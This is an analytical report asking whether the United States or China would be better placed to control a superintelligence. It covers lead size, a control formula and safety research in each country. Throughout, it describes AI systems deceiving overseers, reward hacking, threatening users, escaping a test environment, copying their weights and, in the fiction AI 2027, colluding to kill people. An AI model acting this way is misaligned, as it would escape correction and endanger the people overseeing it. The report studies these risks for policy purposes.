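# Would the United States or China be better placed to control a superintelligence it reached first?

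## What would it mean for a country to control a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, have built the systems that come nearest. If one of these companies built a superintelligence first, the people responsible would have to keep it doing what they intended, and be able to correct or stop it when it didn't. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all worried about losing control of machines in the early decades of computing. Whether American or Chinese institutions would cope better is a much newer question, and all the evidence on it is indirect, because it comes from weaker systems and from how developers and governments have handled them so far.

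### The terms

A system that outdid the best chemists, the best trial lawyers and its own developer's research staff would be a superintelligence. A chess program that can beat every living player would not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives a stricter definition, in which machines surpass humans in every domain. The difference matters little for control, because a system that still wrote mediocre poetry would be no easier to switch off.

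A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company or laboratory that trains it. The best model from two years ago is no longer a frontier model, even though it is as capable as it was then. The US government keeps part of its definition secret. Under an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the National Security Agency, the country's signals-intelligence service, is to judge new models against a secret benchmark and tell developers "as appropriate" which ones qualify, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

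Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers intend, whether or not anyone is watching. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a small example of misalignment. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The reward itself can also be flawed. In another experiment, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

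Containment means technical and physical limits on what a system can reach or do. A customer-service chatbot that can only type replies has few means of escaping, but the same model with access to cloud computing could set up new servers and copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out to them. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. Bengio and colleagues describe an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. Nobody intended this, so the chatbot was misaligned, but its developer could still alter it or switch it off, so this was not loss of control. If the chatbot had already copied its weights to servers the developer did not know about, switching off the original would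 not have stopped the copy.

Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires a system that can undermine its overseers, tends to use that ability, and has been deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. They distinguish this from a slower, passive kind of loss, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them. The comparison between the two countries concerns the active kind.

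### Direction, possession and authority

When officials in Washington or Beijing promise to keep AI under control, they may mean very different things. They may mean that the system does what the people responsible for it want and stops when they tell it to. They may mean that the responsible organisation has the only copy and no thief, rival or employee can run another. Or they may mean that a government or ruling party has the power to decide what the system is for.

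A country can have some of these kinds of control without the others. If a spy copies the weights of a perfectly obedient system, its developer loses sole possession of it, but humans still direct the original. If a system kept in one guarded building deceives its operators, they possess it but cannot direct it. A ministry can also have full legal authority over a system that no longer obeys anyone.

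Which country would be better placed depends on direction and possession. Authority matters where it changes either of these, for better or worse. A government with the power to order a shutdown might rescue a company that had lost control of its system, while a government in a hurry might order the company to remove the system's restraints. Bengio and colleagues list deliberate human instruction as one way a system could come to undermine control.

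### Words that mislead

Chinese policymakers have asked for "controllable" AI (可控, *kekong*) for years. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference of July 2026, notes that the word may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. A model that runs on Chinese chips and is secure against hackers could therefore count as controllable whether or not it does what its developers want. "Loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) is a narrower term, so analysts noticed when Xi Jinping applied it to AI at that conference.

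*Anquan* (安全) is harder to interpret because it means both "safety" and "security". In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and its English version used "safety and security". Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warned in 2025 against reading too much agreement into such texts. He pointed to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead regulator of the internet and AI, had released that March in the name of AI safety. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. When Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two named none and praised government policy instead.

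Colville was arguing against Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who see Chinese thinking moving towards the international concern with systems that escape their makers' control. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 published in September 2025, supports both views in part. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds in it both the Party's usual attention to content and a growing concern about loss of control. So a Chinese promise of *anquan* is evidence about human direction only where the text mentions systems that misbehave. Asking a model about Taiwan tests whether it repeats the approved line, but would not reveal whether it was concealing its abilities from its testers.

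The US government has also made the term "superintelligence" more confusing. On September 29, 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". For now the new term has the old statutory meaning, as the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows. That meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set, including a service that recommends films. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress can adopt, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. Companies may also start using the term in their documents. Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, will make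 it mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), though a binding rule could face a challenge in court.

The old and new usages are now both current, sometimes in the same news story. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from November 2026, Trump is proud that his country leads the world in superintelligence, meaning AI that already exists. A few paragraphs earlier, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of the American company Meta, is talking about something nobody has built when he finds it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

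The same ambiguity appears in diplomacy. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and said that both leaders had agreed to the term, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wants the talks to cover the testing of advanced models, alerts about serious incidents and keeping human judgment in control. These subjects are useful but concern AI in general, and the dialogue's name is not evidence that the two governments have discussed a system more capable than themselves. The word "control" also has more than one meaning in American use. When Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science policy office, rejected "a globalist scheme of control", he meant international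 regulation.

### A conditional question

A country controls a superintelligence if the people responsible for it keep it under their direction and in their possession. We write the probability of control, given that country X builds a superintelligence first, as P(control | X first). This report compares that probability for the United States and China.

Which country is likely to reach superintelligence first is a separate question from which would be better placed to control it. A forecaster could give one country a 90% chance of arriving first and still expect it to handle the system badly. Chinese models currently trail the best American ones, though, so something would have to change for China to arrive first. Perhaps Chinese developers would get many more chips, the Americans would pause, or somebody would steal a model. Each of these would put somewhat different people in charge of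 the system, under different pressures, so a careful answer has to consider how the country got there.

Whether a country would use a superintelligence well is also a separate question from whether the system would obey it. A government that used an obedient superintelligence to spy on its citizens or subdue a neighbour would still control it. Colville's fear that AI will help authoritarian governments shape public opinion is about who would use such a system better, a question many people will consider more important. A government's purposes affect control only indirectly, for instance if a ruler in a hurry for a weapon accepts a system that engineers have barely tested.

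### The chain that control needs

A country can keep control of a superintelligence if the system is aligned from the start, or if someone detects that it is misaligned and stops it. Detection gets harder as models learn to tell tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Whoever detects the misalignment must tell someone with the power to act, even when the news will lead to losses. That person must act before the system does something irreversible, and the halt must stop every running copy.

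Written as a formula, the chance of keeping control is

P = a + (1 − a) × d × r × t × h

The table sets out the factors with invented numbers for two unnamed states.

| Factor | Chance that... | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | the system is aligned | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| d | someone detects the fault, if there is one | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| r | the report reaches a person with power to act | 0.9 | 0.6 |
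| t | that person acts in time | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| h | the halt works | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| P | control survives | about 0.66 | about 0.56 |

In A, a rescue succeeds with a chance of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.324. A rescue is needed half the time, so it adds 0.162 to the 0.5 chance that the system is aligned, for a total of 0.662. In B, a rescue succeeds with a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.274. The system has a 0.6 chance of being misaligned, so a rescue adds 0.164 to the 0.4 chance that it is aligned, for a total of 0.564.

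The two rescue terms are almost equal, because people in A notice faults and pass the news on, while officials in B act fast and can enforce a shutdown. A's whole advantage therefore comes from alignment. That result could easily be reversed. If B had A's detection and reporting and stayed otherwise the same, its chance would rise to about 0.73 and pass A's. Because the rescue steps are multiplied together, improving the one with the smallest probability helps most. Raising A's chance of timely action from 0.5 to 0.8 would add almost ten percentage points, while a flawless halt would add less than two.

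A system might be capable enough to defeat every later step. It might hide its fault from the testers, persuade the one engineer who noticed that nothing is wrong, or copy itself abroad before the order to stop arrives. If any of the later factors is zero, their product is zero, and P falls to a, which is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. B would then gain nothing by hiring twice as many inspectors. Wang's doubt about a system a thousand times more capable than people points towards this case. Bengio and colleagues record that other experts expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour, or think that AI systems will never be able to defeat it.

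Much of the comparison depends on that disagreement, because it determines how much the inspectors, ministries and courts of either country matter. They matter to some degree even on the more pessimistic view, because a superintelligence would have weaker predecessors that people can still halt. If engineers find and understand a fault in a predecessor, it can serve as a warning about the system that comes after it.

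The formula is an aid to thought. Nobody can measure its factors, and they are not independent. Multiplying them is valid if each factor is the chance of one step given that the earlier steps went as described, but it is then risky to change one factor while holding the others fixed, as the example did. A developer that is good at alignment research is probably also good at detecting faults. Engineers may report less to state officials who can shut down anything overnight, for fear of what a report would set off. The formula also treats control as a single trial, but a real developer would retrain and extend its system repeatedly. If control had a 0.95 chance of surviving each new version, it would have about a 0.6 chance of surviving ten.

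Theft is a separate way to fail, because a thief could copy the weights of even a perfectly aligned system, remove the restraints and run the copy. P is the chance that humans direct the system the developer holds, so the chance of both directing the system and keeping it from being stolen cannot be higher than P.

### The developers

In both countries, company employees would be the first to face these problems. The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta, and SpaceXAI (which Elon Musk runs). The leaders of all five and of the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump on frontier models in September 2026, as Arnold & Porter note.

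More companies are competing in China. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu AI, Huawei and a subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, all signed the pledge of December 2024. Moonshot AI is another competitor, and its Kimi K3 model, released during the Shanghai conference of July 2026, alarmed policymakers in Washington. Chinese developers specialise in open-weight models. Anyone can download and alter the weights of such a model, so its developer gives up sole possession on the day of release. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, sees two pressures against publishing weights, the rising cost of training and the growing danger of releasing stronger models. But she took Xi's speech at the conference as a sign that China is not ready to abandon the practice.

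## How much would the size of the lead matter?

A developer with a large enough lead can stop to test and repair its system without losing first place. Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of its Chinese rivals when its testers catch the newest model lying to them. If the engineers need five months to find and fix the cause, they will still be three months ahead. With a two-month lead, they would have to choose between finishing the repair and staying in first place.

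Extra time can raise the chance that the system is aligned from the start and that someone notices if it isn't. The leader also gives up less by stopping, so a decision-maker who learns that the system is misaligned is more likely to act. These benefits disappear if the leader uses the time to get further ahead. Five months also won't help much if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence or would learn how in that time.

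Progress may speed up sharply once AI systems do most of the work of AI research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer is six months ahead of another when it automates its research and starts to move ten times as fast. By the time the follower automates too, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. If the follower has fewer chips and moves only five times as fast, it needs a year to cover the same ground, so the lead has grown from six months to twelve. The leader could then pause for longer without being overtaken, but testers who used to have six months between one model and the next would have about eighteen days to notice that a pause was needed.

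### The present gap

Several organisations tried to measure the gap in 2026, including Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives a figure for general ability in *China's AI runs on American chips*.

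| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | best open-weight models against best closed ones | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, in five fields | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI reads them | the same model | about 2 months |
| UK AISI, July | two Chinese open-weight models against closed ones, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
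| 80,000 Hours | best Chinese models against best American ones, on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The two figures for DeepSeek's model differ because CAISI added tests whose questions are not public. On problems from a published mathematics competition, V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so CAISI's figure is probably the better guide. CAISI is part of the US government, but it committed to its set of tests in advance.

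Epoch AI's estimate that the followers are four months behind rests on a lenient test for catching up. For each day, its researchers take the best open-weight model and find the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. They count the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled sets of scores. If they require it to have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. They also compare open models with closed ones, which is a fair stand-in for comparing China with the United States only because most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models.

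The trend is unclear. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months between 2023 and October 2025, so the gap in general ability grew a little. The gap in hacking shrank from the 6–10 months that UK AISI measured through most of 2025. UK AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that it was stronger than the earlier Chinese models but still well short of the American ones. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. They did not convert this difference into a lag in months.

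By the autumn, news reports disagreed about whether China was catching up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is state-owned, and a gap in scores is hard to convert into a lead measured in time. If one model answers 99% of questions correctly and another 96%, the gap is only three points, but the weaker model makes four times as many mistakes. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as export controls tightened and American companies cracked down on copying.

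Six to eight months is a reasonable working figure for the American lead in general ability, but it describes models that outsiders can test. American developers do not always release their strongest systems, as Epoch AI points out. For control, the lead that matters is between the systems inside the laboratories.

The causes of the gap also matter. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute, according to 80,000 Hours, and researchers estimate that this alone should put China about 13 months behind, or a little over three months for each doubling. Chinese developers narrow the gap by distillation, which means putting millions of questions to a stronger model and training their own on its answers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that this closes about half the gap, as much as having four times as many chips would. Because distillation requires a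 stronger model to copy, it can keep a follower close behind but can't put it in front.

### The case for a long lead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a long American lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and progress to speed up sharply. During this period, he thinks, the leading developer may need to stop for six months to make sure it can still trust its systems, or move a large share of its compute from new capabilities to alignment research. He argues that a country two years ahead could use part of its lead to do this, while a country two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety" and would rush on for fear of its rival.

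He doubts that a treaty could do the same job. If a few months' advantage decides who dominates whom, each side has too much to gain from secretly breaking it. He would rather see the United States get so far ahead that China knows it can't win, and then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for agreeing to safety rules.

The present US lead is barely long enough for the plan, since a six-month delay would use up nearly all of its six to eight months. The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner calls healthy is three or four times as long. A Chinese developer two years ahead could also stop for six months just as safely. Aschenbrenner wants the lead to be American mainly because he fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with an obedient superintelligence, which has little bearing on whether the system would obey.

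A long lead is also no use if the people who have it don't feel that they do. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says Americans keep finding new reasons to believe that China is about to win, such as its electricity supply or its engineering graduates, even though Chinese models keep testing behind American ones. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and should therefore make it as large as possible. If Qian is right, a larger lead might not be enough, because Americans' fear of losing doesn't depend on the measured gap, and they could be as unwilling to slow down with a lead of two years as with one of six months.

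### The case against racing for one

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions of people who want to race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. They grant that a superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, great enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, and that governments know this. A race makes sense only if both assumptions are true.

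If a system improved slowly, neither country would gain a decisive advantage, because the other would keep up or intervene. A decisive advantage would require extremely fast improvement, which would also make the system hardest to control. Methods that worked on one model may fail on a far more capable one, and there would be no time to develop new ones. Losing control would also be more dangerous, because a system that could defeat any army in the world could defeat its owner's.

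The United States may also struggle to keep a long lead without provoking China. If Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence would leave them defenceless, they would have strong reasons to steal it or to attack the data centres before it was finished. They might hold off if they thought they could win the race themselves, but then the race would be close and the United States would have lost its safety margin.

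Katzke and Futerman think both governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if each expected the other to. In their example, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build. They see a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they think would be just as bad for the United States. The officials will therefore build it. If they could verify that China was holding back too, they would no longer have a reason to.

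Katzke and Futerman disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about whether to race. Like him, they expect a close race to draw resources away from control research, and nothing in their argument suggests that a developer would be safer with a two-month lead than with a two-year one. But they do undermine the idea that a country could build a two-year lead and use it without interference. If progress turns out to be gradual, contrary to their starting assumption, the length of the lead matters less, because the leader would lose less by pausing and would have more time for testing in any case.

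### The price of caution

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that the kind of safety rules American legislators were debating in 2025 would reduce an American lead only slightly. These rules would make the largest developers publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could hack infrastructure or help to make biological weapons. Alexander put the cost of the tests at about $25 million, or about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more that the next big training run would cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the figure nearer to 1%. Outside audits and devices for tracking chips might add another 1%. If the United States could train a model 10 times as large as China's best without these measures, it could train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

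Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in compute as worth one to two years. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, a drop from tenfold to 9.8-fold would shorten the lead by about three to six days. He also considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such burdens accumulate. Ten burdens of 10% each would multiply the cost of training by 2.6 and shorten the lead by five to ten months, as much as the whole measured lead. But he thinks selling China advanced chips is a far more realistic danger. It could cut the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold, and by the same conversion a lead of one to two years would fall to between four and seven months.

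His estimate is persuasive for the rules he had in mind, but it leaves out the time needed to respond when a test finds a problem. That may use up the entire lead, even though the tests themselves are quick. A developer that discovers a misaligned model has to work out what went wrong and perhaps train the model again, and nobody can predict how long that will take. Aschenbrenner's six-month halt is another delay of this kind.

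*AI 2027*, a work of fiction that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings. In both, researchers at an American company find signs that their best system is working against them, while a Chinese competitor is about two months behind. The committee in charge must decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending it does, and the system designs a successor that is loyal to it. The successor later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and together they kill nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee restricts the system, confirms that it has been deceiving them, shuts it down and builds one whose reasoning they can read. Meanwhile, the government gives the company compute from its American rivals so that it can stay ahead. The two-month lead is the same in both endings, so the story illustrates how little a lead settles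 by itself, though it isn't evidence that events would go this way.

### If China arrived first

The United States has led so far. If China overtook it, how it did so would determine how long China's lead was and how much pressure its developers were under.

A Chinese laboratory might discover a method that needs far fewer chips. American developers have about sixteen times as much compute, so the laboratory would have to use its own about sixteen times as efficiently to overtake them, and it could not take the lead by copying. Alexander observes that most advances by one country soon spread to the other, or the other steals them. Once the Americans had the method, they could run it on their larger supply of compute. China's lead would last about as long as the secret, perhaps months, and the people in charge would know it. They would also have a system much more capable than the one their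 testers had prepared for. Complete secrecy would relieve some of the pressure, since no rival would be chasing them, but they could never be sure the method was still secret.

Of all the ways for China to reach superintelligence first, an American pause may give it the best chance of control, provided that its leaders believed the Americans' reasons for pausing. If American developers were seven months ahead and stopped for a year, Chinese developers who kept up their pace would end the year five months ahead. They might slow down, since they would have no new American models to distil, and the Americans could start again at any time, with more chips. But during the pause China's strongest rivals would not be advancing, and they would probably have explained in public what had frightened them. Chinese developers could use both the warning and the time, and could pause as well without falling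 behind.

A war over Taiwan could disrupt the supply of chips, because TSMC makes the most advanced American designs there. Aschenbrenner compares this to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960. China would suffer too. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Existing American data centres would keep running, so China would overtake the United States slowly, as its own chip factories grew. China's lead might then last for years, but it would be at war or close to it, and its leaders might prefer to have a weapon immediately rather than wait for it to be tested.

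The same shift could happen peacefully if the United States sold China enough chips. Alexander mentions a projection by the Institute for Progress in which aggressive exports give China the advantage in compute. China would then have plenty of chips for testing and a lead that did not depend on a secret. Considering only the lead, China's chance of controlling a superintelligence would be close to the current American chance.

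China would be in the worst position to control a superintelligence if it got there by stealing a model. The theft itself would only bring China level with the model's owner. Aschenbrenner fears that China could steal the weights of a system able to do AI research and then pull ahead by being less careful. But China would gain that lead by skipping tests, and would lose it if it stopped to run them. Its engineers would also be working with a system they had not trained and whose faults they did not know.

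Nobody can reliably estimate how likely these routes are, but China would get a long and peaceful lead only if the United States sold it the chips or stopped development for a long time. American developers are already six to eight months ahead and only have to carry on as they are to arrive first. On the length of the lead alone, the United States would be better placed, though its lead would help only if it used the extra time.

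### Chips for testing

A shortage of chips might also affect control directly. At the Shanghai conference of July 2026, people from Chinese laboratories told Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society that American export controls make AI less safe, because a developer short of compute will test less thoroughly. Several of them said that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) also includes the reply from supporters of the controls that holding China back is the purpose. Chinese engineers estimate that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best, and projections made for Congress suggest that China will not match Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, until 2028.

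Alexander's figures allow a rough check on the Chinese claim. Tests that cost $25 million are 0.1% of a $25 billion training run. For a developer with a sixteenth of the budget, they are 1.6%, which is still affordable. If delay and complexity make the true cost ten times higher, the share rises to 16%, and a company struggling to keep up would be tempted to skip the tests. China's shortage of compute would matter more if safety required a lot of compute, as Aschenbrenner expects. If both countries devoted a quarter of their compute to alignment research, China would have a sixteenth as much for it as the United States.

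The claim has some merit, but the people who make it also want the chips for other reasons. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with the rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. With more chips, they would probably train larger models first.

Supporters of export controls may also be right that the controls provide extra time, but that time goes to the United States. If China reached superintelligence first despite the controls, the American lead would be gone and Chinese developers would still be short of chips for testing. Export controls could therefore raise the chance of keeping a superintelligence under control if the United States reaches it first, and lower that chance if China does.

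## Which country has the deeper research on keeping AI under control?

Even with plenty of chips and a few months to spare, a developer needs safety research to know what to test for and how to fix the faults it finds. By most measures, American companies and the groups around them have done more of this research than their Chinese counterparts, but Chinese output is growing fast, and much of the American work is free to read.

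### What the research consists of

Training for alignment changes a model's behaviour through the examples and rewards it learns from. Interpretability researchers look inside a model for patterns that correspond to concepts or intentions, and might one day be able to detect a lie that isn't evident from the model's output. Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could, for example, break into a network or help someone make a pathogen. Monitoring means watching a model at work, often by using a second model to check its actions and any reasoning it writes down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international agenda for the field, also has a separate heading for assessing loss-of-control risk.

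Much of this work deals with reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville describes an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race. OpenAI has named reward hacking as a main reason its agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Chinese engineers know about the problem too. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

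### Counting Chinese papers

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows AI safety in China, has the best figures on Chinese research. According to its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), its staff collect papers and preprints with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, and keep those about frontier models or about AI for dangerous areas of science. They call a research group "key" if one of its members is among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three of these papers. The main results of the July 2026 edition, reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), complete this table.

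| Period | Papers a month | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| about April to October 2023 | 6 | 13 |
| the next six months | nearly 15 | 11 |
| June 2025 | about 36 | no figure |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

Monthly output has nearly quadrupled in two years. The number of groups fell in 2024 mainly because Concordia had tightened its criteria for inclusion, so the column of group counts is an unreliable measure of growth.

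It is harder to say how much of this research concerns control, because Concordia's categories include watermarking, deepfake detection and the misuse of AI in chemistry, none of which would help an engineer regain control of a system. Alignment was the largest category in 2024. Interpretability was the smallest, partly because Concordia did not count papers on small models, which Chinese interpretability researchers mostly studied.

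These counts cover only Chinese papers, so they can't show which country is ahead. The label "Chinese" is also imprecise, since the key groups of 2024 included Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and some of ByteDance's safety papers came from researchers based in the United States.

China has enough AI researchers to do more research on control. In May 2026, Ling Xin reported in the South China Morning Post on the papers accepted at ICLR, a leading AI conference. Among the 50 institutions that contributed most, mainland China accounted for about 44% of the total, and Chinese universities took the top four places. The papers cover AI in general, but a government or company that wanted more people working on control could recruit some of these researchers.

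### What Chinese institutes study

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to roughly one in ten of the papers Concordia counts. Its director, Zhou Bowen, is known for the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance together, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph of the two. The laboratory maintains OpenCompass, a set of tools for testing models. One of its safety tests, SALAD-Bench, has more than 200 questions on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological harm. Another, FLAMES, checks for harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. The laboratory also trains its own models, so its researchers can try ideas on them, though they compete for resources with colleagues working to make the models more capable.

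Most of the other key groups are at universities. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong has worked on having a weaker model correct a stronger one's answers, which is close to the problem people would face with a superintelligence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers further papers on superalignment, the alignment of systems more capable than their makers, and *AI Safety in China #23* mentions a paper that measures the risk of AI agents replicating themselves. Many projects are more practical. When the AI agent OpenClaw worried Chinese officials in 2026, researchers from Tsinghua University and the company Ant Group published a five-layer scheme for securing it, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The Beijing AI Safety Institute, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, built a tool for auditing OpenClaw.

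Chinese researchers do study control, but the institutions that employ them usually have other priorities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large think tank in the industry ministry, runs a testing platform called Fangsheng. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, its "safety" tests cover gender bias, "public order and morality" and violent content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the near-term likelihood low. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, attributes this attitude to the shortage of chips. He writes that Chinese companies are also trying to get AI systems to improve AI, but have so little compute that they think a runaway acceleration is far off.

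That could change quickly if a Chinese model began to speed up its own development. There are already some signs of change inside the companies. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents and a new safety department at ByteDance.

### The American side

In the United States, AI developers do much of the research themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have teams working on alignment, interpretability and monitoring, and these teams can examine the strongest models months before outsiders can use them. Several independent groups work alongside them. METR measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Redwood Research designs safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get round them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is British but works with American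 developers.

Open weights help outside researchers in the United States and China about equally. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and a doctoral student at Stanford can download and study one just as a student at Tsinghua can, though neither has the same access to Claude or GPT. The difference between the two countries' research therefore lies mostly in the work done inside companies.

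Independent AI safety research has far less money in China than in the West, which widens the research gap. In ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, Nick Corvino estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, not counting developers' own spending. He says independent safety groups in China have "basically no money". China has many billionaires, but its charity law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and most giving goes to established causes such as health and education. Under a law passed in 2016, foreign charities must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities supervise them. Even CnAISDA, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, started without its own budget or staff.

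A few points weaken the comparison. Corvino's figure is his own estimate and covers the whole West. As EconoTimes points out, nobody has measured how much money reaches independent groups in China. His comparison also leaves out state spending, which funds most Chinese safety research. The state can find large sums when it wants to. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), for example, describes an $8.2 billion state-led fund for AI start-ups. If Chinese leaders decided that control was urgent, they could fund thousands of researchers without private donors.

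China would find it harder to fund ideas that officials don't yet take seriously. When Corvino became interested in AI safety in 2019, much of what is now mainstream sounded like science fiction, but small American and British groups worked on it anyway. In China, he writes, a graduate who cares about these risks can look for an underfunded PhD place or one of a handful of jobs. This matters because controlling a superintelligence may require ideas that no ministry or company is asking for today.

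### An experiment with automated researchers

These counts of people and money could soon matter less if AI systems can do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic and reported the results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They picked ten faults that public tests already measure, including lying under pressure, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and seizing power that a task doesn't require. For each fault, a team of five AI agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to repair a small open-weight model.

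After other agents had surveyed the literature, each of the five proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If a model tells the truth 60% of the time and training raises this to 80%, the method has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which penalises methods that do badly on any one test. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would have an ordinary average of 25% but a geometric mean of 20%. If it closed none of the gap on the second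 test, its geometric mean would be zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents.

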